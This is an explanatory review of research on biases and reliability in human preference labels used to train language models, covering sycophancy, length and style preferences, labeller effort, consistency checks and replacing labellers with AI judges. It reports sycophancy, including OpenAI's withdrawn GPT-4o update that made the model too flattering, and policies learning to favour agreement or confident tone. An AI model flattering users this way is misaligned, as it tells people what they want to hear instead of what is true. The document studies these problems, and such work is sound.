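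Flattery here means telling users what they want to hear, which researchers usually call sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for it in the helpfulness comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected for Anthropic. They described the responses by features such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs, and estimated how each feature affected labellers' choices when the others stayed the same. Labellers were somewhat more likely to choose a response that matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences, and this feature was consistently among the best predictors of their choices. They also favoured truthful responses.

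*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) narrows the claim further. It examines Anthropic's data, Community Alignment and votes from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), and considers whether it was appropriate to agree with the user. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the difference varied between datasets. The difference was often largest where agreement was appropriate. Labels may therefore encourage flattery in some kinds of conversation and not in others, and an average over a whole dataset would hide this.

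In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, within days of release because the update had made the model too flattering. OpenAI wrote that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

This is evidence about users and only indirectly about paid labellers. A user rates an answer in their own conversation, often about their own plans or opinions, and has no instructions to follow. A labeller who compares two answers to a stranger's question has less reason to favour the one that agrees with the stranger. Anthropic's labellers fall in between, because they judged responses to messages they had written themselves.

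### Finding unwanted preferences in a dataset

Researchers looked for preferences for length, confidence and flattery because they already suspected them. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that does not require researchers to suspect a preference in advance. It converts each response into a string of numbers that represents its content, and subtracts one response's numbers from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then describes each difference using 32 features, of which only about four apply to a typical pair. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the responses. The researchers keep the description only if another language model can use it to tell which response in new pairs has more of the feature. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes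 a response's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

They applied the method to seven datasets. The table gives some of the results.

| Dataset | Who chose | Feature of the response | Change in win rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's data | Paid labellers | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 |
| Anthropic's data | Paid labellers | Gives advice without asking a clarifying question | +7 |
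| PRISM | Paid participants | Won't give an opinion on a controversial subject | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Paid labellers | Is optimistic and leaves out criticism | +12 |
| Community Alignment | Paid labellers | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| LMArena | Visitors to the site | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | Visitors to the site | Refuses the request | −31 |

The sustainability result shows why researchers still have to read the examples. Movva and colleagues found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the prompts concerned, and labellers seem to have disliked the digression. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, because three quarters of Community Alignment's labellers described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model might still learn to mark down any mention of sustainability, even when a user asks about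 it. Similarly, Anthropic's labellers may have wanted a useful answer where one was possible, but a model could learn from their choices never to admit doubt.

The features capture much of what drives people's choices. They achieved about two thirds of an ordinary reward model's improvement over guessing. When labellers had written their reasons, 60% matched a feature the method found in that pair, compared with 33% for features chosen at random from the rest. But the estimates are correlations. The researchers also left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics, because the numerical representation probably doesn't record whether an answer is right. The method could therefore detect a preference for confidence, but not whether the confident answers were false.

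In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) instead search for a short list of written principles from which a language model can reconstruct the labels. The list is easy to read and to compare with the instructions labellers received. In Movva and colleagues' own comparison, the method found fewer statistically significant preferences than theirs and missed the LMArena voters' dislike of refusals.

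Researchers who know what they want can instead compare intended features with unintended ones. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to tag the responses in Anthropic's 160,800 comparisons for 19 features. They treated helpfulness and harmlessness as intended and the other 17 as unintended. They then estimated how many points each feature added to an open reward model's scores before and after the model was trained on this dataset.

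The results were more encouraging than those for length. Before training on these labels, the model scored a harmless response 0.85 points lower than a harmful one, other things being equal. Afterwards, it scored the harmless response 2.09 points higher. The reward for eloquence fell from 1.40 points to 0.81, so the scores depended more on harmlessness, as intended, and less on style.

The reward model remained somewhat sensitive to tone. The researchers had a language model reword about 1% of the comparisons without changing their meaning. If the rewording made the chosen response sound less positive, or the rejected one more positive, the odds that the reward model switched to the rejected response rose by 12 or 13%. The effect is small, since it would raise a 10% chance to about 11%.

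The line between intended and unintended features is also partly arbitrary. The unintended group included refusing a request and breaching someone's privacy, although both affect whether a response is harmless. A developer using the method would need a list of unintended features that reflects its own aims. It would also have to check the language model's tags, because some changed when a different model did the tagging.

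### What the remedies achieve

Developers can try to remove a bias towards longer responses from the data, the reward model or the policy's training. Singhal and colleagues tested all three and compared the resulting policies using language models that imitate human judges.

The most direct way to remove a preference for length is to discard comparisons until, for any given difference in length, the longer answer wins as often as the shorter one. This worked well on the Stack Exchange data. The policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, compared with 257 after standard training, and the simulated judges preferred them 57% of the time. On WebGPT, however, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, because it could learn little from the data besides length.

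Subtracting points for length during the policy's training was less reliable, and on two of the three datasets the reward then did not rise. Adding artificial comparisons, in which an answer to the question beats an answer to some other question, worked better on WebGPT. It roughly halved the correlation between score and length without reducing accuracy, and the policy's answers averaged 139 tokens instead of 230, with no clear loss of quality. But it did worse than standard training on the dataset of generated preferences, and no method worked on all three datasets.

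Researchers can also correct labels that express a specific unwanted preference. LMArena's voters often chose a harmful answer over a refusal. When Movva and colleagues reversed the 1,000 votes that showed this preference most strongly, a reward model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%. Its scores on other tests did not change measurably. This method works only for preferences that researchers have already found and are willing to overrule.

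Scoring accuracy and style separately helps with the problem of confident tone only if people can judge accuracy without being swayed by style. Hosking and colleagues' labellers missed most of the factual errors in authoritative answers even though they were asked about errors separately. Asking about errors before asking for an overall score may help. People who had just looked for errors gave overall scores that matched those errors more closely than the scores of people who hadn't looked for errors did. However, the first group had marked the errors themselves, so part of the closer match may just reflect people agreeing with their own judgements.

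Giving labellers more time to check facts is more promising. Hosking and colleagues told labellers to look up claims on Wikipedia or Google, but paid them £0.60 to check two answers for seven kinds of error. The median pay came to more than £13 an hour, so the typical labeller spent less than three minutes on each pair, enough to look up one or two claims at most. The experiment shows that an instruction to check facts achieves little without the time to do it. The gain from search tools and strict checking in the Skywork project also supports this, although the researchers did not test extra time separately.

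The case for expert labellers rests on less evidence. The "experts" in Hosking and colleagues' study were the researchers, who found several times as many errors as the paid labellers. The researchers may have known more or only taken more care. A fair test would have specialists and ordinary labellers judge the same answers with the same time and tools. Specialists would probably help most with mistakes that are hard to look up, such as an unsound medical inference, but there is no obvious reason to expect them to have a weaker preference for bullet points.

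### When the preference is reasonable

Some of what researchers call bias may be good judgement or harmless taste. A longer answer often contains more information, and Singhal and colleagues accept that length can be a legitimate aim. In an experiment that supports this view, they replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, the simulated judges preferred the resulting policy to the original model 56% of the time, almost as often as they preferred the policy trained on human labels (58%). Its answers averaged 118 tokens. When the researchers instead took the longest of eight answers from the original model, these averaged 141 tokens but were preferred only 48% of the time. Training for length must therefore have changed something besides length, perhaps by making the answers more descriptive. Even so, the reward model, trained on thousands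 of human judgements, did little better than a formula based only on length.

Formatting is more a matter of taste. Most of Community Alignment's labellers preferred lists, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. Learning this one preference for each person slightly improved predictions of their later choices, whereas Eldagla and colleagues found no measurable gain from adjusting for all of a person's preferences at once. The majority's preference for lists is an error only if labellers are standing in for researchers who want plain prose.

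A preference for a confident but false answer is harder to defend, because the labeller presumably wanted a true one and didn't notice the mistake. Whether a response should agree with the user depends on the case. If a user correctly says that a medicine is unsafe in pregnancy, the model should agree, and labellers are right to reward it. But if the user is right in nearly all the comparisons, a reward model that learns to favour agreement can predict the labels as well as one that learns to favour correct answers. To teach it the difference, researchers need comparisons in which the user is wrong and one response corrects them. For the same reason, they need comparisons that include long answers that add nothing and confident answers that are false, and labellers with enough time to identify them.

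## Do labels record a considered judgement?

Labellers who have enough time to check an answer may still not check it, and the label looks the same either way. A label is only useful if someone read the outputs and formed a view, whether labellers are standing in for researchers or judging for themselves. Labellers may instead guess to save effort, have no settled opinion to report, or give the comparison to a chatbot. A check that detects one of these problems can miss the others.

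### Paying for effort that nobody can see

A developer can't see how carefully each labeller worked, and can't tell from the finished model either, because it is trained on many people's labels. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, treat this as a problem of contract design. In their model, a labeller judges a share η of the comparisons carefully and labels the rest effectively at random. Raising η takes effort. The developer can't pay for η directly, so it checks a sample of labels and bases part of the pay on how many pass. The labeller knows these terms when choosing how much care to take.

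How well it works to pay labellers by their pass rate depends on how much the pass rate rises with extra care. Suppose that judging one more comparison in every hundred carefully costs a labeller $1 of effort over a pay period. With an informative check, this might raise the expected pass rate by 0.45 percentage points, so the company has to pay at least $2.22 per point to make the effort worthwhile. With a poor check, the rise might be only 0.13 points, and the company has to pay at least $7.69 per point. If the company inspects 100 labels, luck alone moves the pass rate by about 3 points with the informative check and 5 with the poor one. The pay of a labeller who works equally hard every month would then vary by about $7 with the informative check and $37 with the poor one.

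Most people dislike swings in pay and want higher average pay to accept them. In the model, this extra pay is the company's cost from imperfect checks. If labellers cared only about their average pay, the company could avoid this cost by making pay depend strongly enough on the checks.

Liu, Wang and colleagues compare two simple contracts. One adds a fixed bonus if enough labels pass, and the other makes pay rise in proportion to the pass rate. A bonus mostly motivates people near the cut-off, since someone safely above it gains little from more care. Under both contracts, the company does worse than if it could see effort directly. With n checks, this loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n under proportional pay, but only in proportion to 1/√(n log n) with a bonus. Going from 100 checks to 400 would cut the loss to about a quarter under proportional pay and to a little under half with a bonus.

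These results come from mathematics and simulations based on public datasets. They depend on the assumption that labellers can pass more checks only by taking more care, but in 2019 some of Scale AI's freelancers passed its check questions by picking the longest option.

### Expert answers or the labeller's own earlier answer

The usual check compares a label with an expert's answer. In the model, the chance that they match is

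(1 + cη) / 2

where c measures how strongly careful labellers and the expert lean the same way. For one comparison, c = 4(p − ½)(q − ½), where p is the chance that a careful labeller prefers output A and q the chance that the expert does. If both are 95% likely to prefer A, c is 0.81. If both are only 60% likely to, c is 0.04. A perfectly careful labeller then matches the expert 52% of the time, and a coin matches 50% of the time.

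Checking labels against an expert's answers works less well on subjective tasks, even when the expert is excellent, because careful labellers disagree with the expert so often that their answers look much like guesses. The check is weaker still if the expert's tastes differ from the labeller's.

Liu, Wang and colleagues propose showing the labeller some comparisons twice and measuring how often the two answers match. If a labeller rarely changes their answers when working carefully, the match rate falls noticeably when they start guessing, however much other people disagree about the outputs. The formula for the chance of a match has the same form, but c now depends on how stable the labeller's own answers are.

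The table estimates how many checks are needed to distinguish a labeller who always judges carefully from one who guesses on a fifth of comparisons, with a 5% risk of error in each direction. The expert rows use the labeller–researcher agreement rates for OpenAI's summarisation project (77%) and Anthropic's early assistants (63%), on the assumption that all those labellers were fully attentive.

| Check | Always careful | Guesses on a fifth | Checks needed |
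|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's answer, clearer task | 77% | 72% | about 700 |
| Expert's answer, more subjective task | 63% | 60% | about 3,800 |
| Own earlier answer, very stable labeller | 95% | 86% | about 110 |
| Own earlier answer, less stable labeller | 85% | 78% | about 330 |

The researchers themselves estimate that experts would need to inspect fewer labels, 100 to 500 per labeller on three of four public datasets and far fewer on the fourth, where most comparisons had a clear answer. This estimate assumes an ideal test that also uses the true share of people who prefer each output. Even a few hundred labels is a lot to inspect for a labeller who produces 1,000 a week. A company that can pay experts to check that many could have them do the labelling instead, although it would then need a way to check the experts.

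Repeats miss some careless labellers. The model treats careless answers as random, but a labeller who always picks the longer output makes the same choice both times and passes every check. So does someone who remembers their first answer. Paying for consistency would reward labellers who follow a simple rule over those who think carefully, because a person who weighs several considerations may reasonably change their mind on a close call. Swapping the order of the outputs catches people who always click on the left, but not those who follow length or tone. Repeats are best for finding people who guess, while finding shared shortcuts still requires expert answers on comparisons where the shortcut leads to the wrong choice.

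### Estimating how carefully ordinary users choose

Some developers ask a chatbot's users to choose between two answers to their own question. Users know what they wanted, but the developer can't add check questions to their conversations or ask them to judge the same answers again. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) instead proposes generating one answer with a stronger model and the other with a weaker one, then recording how often each user picks the stronger model's answer.

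If attentive people prefer the stronger model's answer with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η picks it with probability

½ + η(μ − ½)

Suppose μ is 70%. A user who picks the stronger model 70% of the time has an estimated attentiveness of 1, one who picks it 60% of the time has 0.5, and one who picks it half the time seems to be clicking at random. But with 100 choices, the share has a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points, or about 0.25 on the attentiveness scale. The method therefore also estimates how attentiveness varies across all users, which improves the estimate for each user. The developer then trains only on labels from users who seem attentive. Cai and Li report that this filtering improved the trained models in their experiments.

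The result depends on μ, which cannot be estimated from the choices alone. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time might be fully attentive with μ at 60%, or mostly guessing with μ at 100%. Cai and Li suggest estimating μ by having engineers or language experts label a few tens of examples. With 50 examples, the standard error would be about 6.5 points, which is large when μ is only 20 points above chance.

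Cai and Li's main analysis also assumes that μ is the same for everyone. A careful user who prefers the weaker model's shorter answers would therefore get a low attentiveness score, and the filter would remove their labels. Cai and Li propose grouping similar users or taking users' questions into account, which could help if people's preferences depend on what they ask about.

### Do labellers have stable opinions?

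A labeller can read both outputs attentively and still have no settled view. Survey researchers have studied this since the 1960s, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people's answers to the same political questions changed almost at random between interviews. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that preference labels have the same problem, particularly on questions about values. People may answer without having an opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

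They looked for cases in which one person had scored two very similar items at least 15 points apart on a scale of about 100 points, which is roughly one standard deviation of the differences within a person's scores. Their data came from PRISM, whose participants rated chatbots' answers, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were. In PluriHarms, 36% of similar pairs were inconsistent by this measure.

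The figure for PRISM is less clear, because the main table lists 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 (20%) while the appendix lists 24,138 out of 43,933 (55%) at the same similarity threshold. The larger set may include different models' answers to one message, which participants had good reason to score differently. Only 65 of the 136 pairs had identical questions and answers. In 44 of those 65, the answers also came from the same model, and the researchers sorted these 44 by likely explanation.

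| Likely explanation | Cases | Example | Scores from one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real opinion | 25 | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Opinion formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Confusion or inattention | 4 | An answer that only repeated the user's question | 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled view | 1 | An answer agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person | 63 and 85 |

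The classification depends on the researchers' judgement of what someone could plausibly have an opinion about. It covers only inconsistent cases, so it doesn't show how often people gave identical answers similar scores. PRISM's participants also saw several models' answers together in many cases, so a polite greeting may get 100 beside three poor answers and 50 beside three better ones, even if the person's taste hasn't changed.

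PluriHarms compared people's ratings of requests that the researchers considered equivalent apart from the wording. Across three such pairs, 17% of people's paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 and a reworded version 0. But the first version's average rating was 15 points higher, so many people may have thought the wording made a real difference. Two versions of a question about finding weaknesses in software provide stronger evidence of inconsistency. Their average ratings were almost equal, yet 22% of people rated them more than 30 points apart.

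Comparisons may be more stable than these scores. Someone who gives an answer 87 one day and 54 the next might still prefer it to the alternative both times. If people do change their choices at random, the labels become noisier, while wording that pushes most people the same way creates a systematic difference.

### Would removing inconsistent labellers remove minority views?

Ghafouri and colleagues found that keeping only the more consistent labellers in PluriHarms would have reversed the majority's verdict of harmful or harmless on 18.6% of requests. Their simulation drew five people at a time and used a rating of 50 as the dividing line between the two.

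The 18.6% figure is hard to interpret because the appendix reports two counts. When only the more consistent half of the labellers voted, 17 verdicts changed, and when only the less consistent half voted, 11 did. The figure could be 17 out of about 91 requests, or both counts combined out of about 150. If it combines them, removing the less consistent labellers changed only about 11% of verdicts. Removing half the labellers at random would also change some borderline verdicts, so that is the right comparison for judging the effect of inconsistency.

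This analysis also measured inconsistency differently from the 15-point rule. The researchers grouped requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation expected from random groups of the same person's ratings. A ratio near 0 means the person rates everything in a theme alike, and a ratio near 1 means knowing the theme doesn't help to predict the rating.

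A thoughtful person can have a high ratio. Suppose two people rate five requests about self-injury and five about computer security. The first gives 90 to everything about self-injury and 20 to everything about security, so their ratio is 0. The second rates each request by its purpose, giving 90 to the two requests in each theme from people who want to cause harm and 20 to the three from people who want to prevent it. The second person's ratio is about 1, the same as for random ratings, even though they applied a clear rule.

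People with high ratios also rated requests as less harmful. The less consistent half gave ratings 13 points lower on average, and the correlation between a person's ratio and average rating was −0.65. Removing people with high ratios therefore makes the labels stricter. Some of them were probably careless, but others may have believed that an adult should be able to ask about dangerous subjects, or may have judged each request in more detail. The ratio doesn't show which of these explanations applies to a given person.

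Age, ethnicity, politics, education and several psychological traits explained very little of the variation in people's ratios, which is some evidence that filtering wouldn't silence a particular group. Filtering could still narrow the range of opinions, because people who hold a minority view don't necessarily belong to the same demographic group.

Researchers could test the permissive labellers by showing them the same requests again a week or two later. Those who gave the same low ratings would probably hold a real view, unlike those whose ratings varied widely. PluriHarms contains no repeated requests, so it can't be used for this test. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of items, with at least 20 others in between. For five labellers with 2,000 items each, repeating 5% would mean 100 repeats per person and add $250 to a $5,000 budget. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open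 whether filtering or weighting labels by consistency would improve a reward model.

Showing labellers the same comparison twice doesn't reveal whether they understand the question differently from each other. One may always take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may always take it to mean comforting. Both would pass this consistency check, so researchers would have to interview them or compare their answers across many items to discover the difference.

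### Working conditions and a proposed audit

People who are rushed or underpaid have more reason to choose quickly. At $1 a comparison, someone who spends three minutes on each earns $20 an hour, and someone who spends one minute earns $60. Hourly pay, which OpenAI's second summarisation project used, removes this incentive to rush. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend setting realistic times and reviewing unusually fast answers.

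In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that working conditions might also affect what labellers prefer. They hypothesise that people who spend long periods reading about abuse, violence or suicide come to favour responses that offer immediate emotional support and are slow to suggest practical help. They present no direct evidence that this has happened to people who compare outputs. The evidence they cite for psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where press and academic accounts describe disturbing material, high workloads, insecure contracts and little mental health support.

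The possibility is worth checking because, by the paper's calculations, a small shift in the labels can produce a much larger shift in the trained policy. Suppose that labellers make 20% of comparisons under strain, and that strain raises the chance of choosing the more comforting response by 15 percentage points. Across all the labels, they would then choose the comforting response 3 points more often, for instance 53% of the time instead of 50%. The reward model would learn a score gap of 0.12, and by the formula used for the bereaved user, a policy trained with β = 0.1 would write the comforting version about 77% of the time.

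Hiring more people under the same conditions wouldn't remove the shift. It would also add less information than hiring the same number of independent labellers, because the answers of people who share a workplace and a workload may shift together. If 1,000 labellers work in groups of 200 and answers within each group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent labellers. Nobody has measured this correlation for preference labelling, so the 0.1 is only an illustration.

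Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose using the order and timing of labels to look for the effect. If they are right, a labeller should favour unconditional support more after seeing more distressing material, and the change should be strongest on conversations about crisis or loneliness. If preferences stay stable after researchers account for topic, model version and changes in instructions, that would weaken the hypothesis. The drift check in OpenAI's summarisation project tracked one overall preference rate, so it could easily have missed a change confined to one subject.

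Only companies that hold the labellers' records can run the most direct test. Outsiders can examine how finished models respond to distressed users, but this is much weaker evidence because a company may have deliberately trained its model to be warm, and differences in system instructions or later training could produce the same pattern.

### Labellers who use AI to choose

A labeller who pastes both outputs into a chatbot and copies its choice can finish in seconds. A company can remove the labellers it catches doing this, but it can't tell from their number how common the practice is, because others may go undetected.

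The usual quality checks are poorly suited to finding these labellers. A chatbot often gives the same choice when it sees the same pair again, so its user can pass a test of consistency. If the chatbot is good at the task, its user will match the experts' answers too. Agreement among labellers may even rise. Suppose that any two labellers who work independently agree on 72% of comparisons, then 40% of them begin to copy the same chatbot, which also agrees with each independent labeller 72% of the time. Both members of a pair use the chatbot in 16% of pairs, and they always agree. The overall rate becomes

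0.16 × 100% + 0.84 × 72% = 76.5%

The company would measure higher agreement but receive fewer independent judgements. Any bias in the chatbot, such as towards long or confident answers, would affect all the copied labels.

Response times and written reasons can help show whether labellers made their own judgements. A labeller who chooses between two long answers in ten seconds has probably not read them, and several people who give almost identical reasons may have used the same tool. A company could also include comparisons on which attentive people and popular chatbots usually choose differently. It would have to replace these whenever the chatbots changed, and a single suspicious choice wouldn't prove anything. Recording labellers' screens would give stronger evidence but would intrude on their work.

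A ban on all AI tools may also lower the quality of factual labels, since such tools seem to have helped the Skywork annotators. But the Skywork researchers had planned for their use. Secret use is more harmful because the developer doesn't know which labels reflect a person's judgement, and may unknowingly train a model on another model's preferences.

### When a model may replace a labeller

If a model's choices are good enough, a developer could use the model openly and pay fewer people. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test for this decision. At least three people and the model label the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen examples. The researchers then leave out one person at a time and check whether the model or that person agrees more closely with the rest.

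For example, suppose four labellers remain after leaving out Maria, and three of them prefer output A. Choosing A scores 0.75 and choosing B scores 0.25. If the model chooses A and Maria chooses B, the model scores higher, and if both choose A, they tie. The researchers then calculate the share of examples on which the model scored at least as high as Maria and the share on which she scored at least as high as the model, so ties count towards both.

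Because the model is cheaper than Maria, the researchers subtract an allowance, ε, from her share before they compare the two, so the model can pass without doing better than her. Suppose that in 100 comparisons the model wins 15, Maria wins 15 and they tie on 70. Both have a share of 0.85. With ε = 0.1, a test of whether 0.85 is greater than 0.75 gives a p-value of about 0.035, so the model would beat her at the usual 5% level, but it wouldn't without the allowance. The choice of ε therefore has a large effect on the outcome, and researchers should make it before they see the results.

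Calderon and colleagues repeat the test for each labeller and correct for the number of tests. They consider the replacement justified if the model beats at least half of the labellers, although they suggest a stricter threshold when mistakes would have serious consequences. They tried six models and four ways of prompting them on ten datasets, and at least one combination passed on nine of the datasets. Picking the best of up to 24 combinations favours lucky ones, so a developer should test the chosen combination again on new examples. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, which newer models have since overtaken.

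A model does better on the test if it is close to the majority. In the earlier example of the bereaved user, six of ten labellers preferred the general response and four preferred the one that mentioned faith. Suppose the same people split this way on every comparison, and a model always sides with the six. When the researchers leave out someone from the majority, the model ties with that person. When they leave out someone from the minority, the model agrees with six of the nine who remain and the person with three. The model therefore passes against all ten with any positive allowance, but using it in place of the labellers would turn a six-to-four split into a unanimous vote. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified version of the test for subjective tasks that takes account of minority opinions.

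Whether the basic test is suitable depends on what labellers are for. If they extend the researchers' judgement, a developer should compare the model with the researchers. Calderon and colleagues describe a version of the test that uses a single expert. If labellers provide evidence, replacing them with a model would lose the independence of their mistakes. A majority vote among people corrects some of their independent mistakes, but asking one model three times helps little if it repeats the same error. If labellers have authority because they represent the public, using a model instead gives them no say, even if it predicts their choices perfectly.

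A pass also applies only to the kind of outputs in the test, so the developer would need people to label new examples regularly as training changes what the policy writes. Those people have to make their own choices, because if most of them secretly use the chatbot that the developer is testing, the chatbot will pass when its labels are mostly compared with its own.
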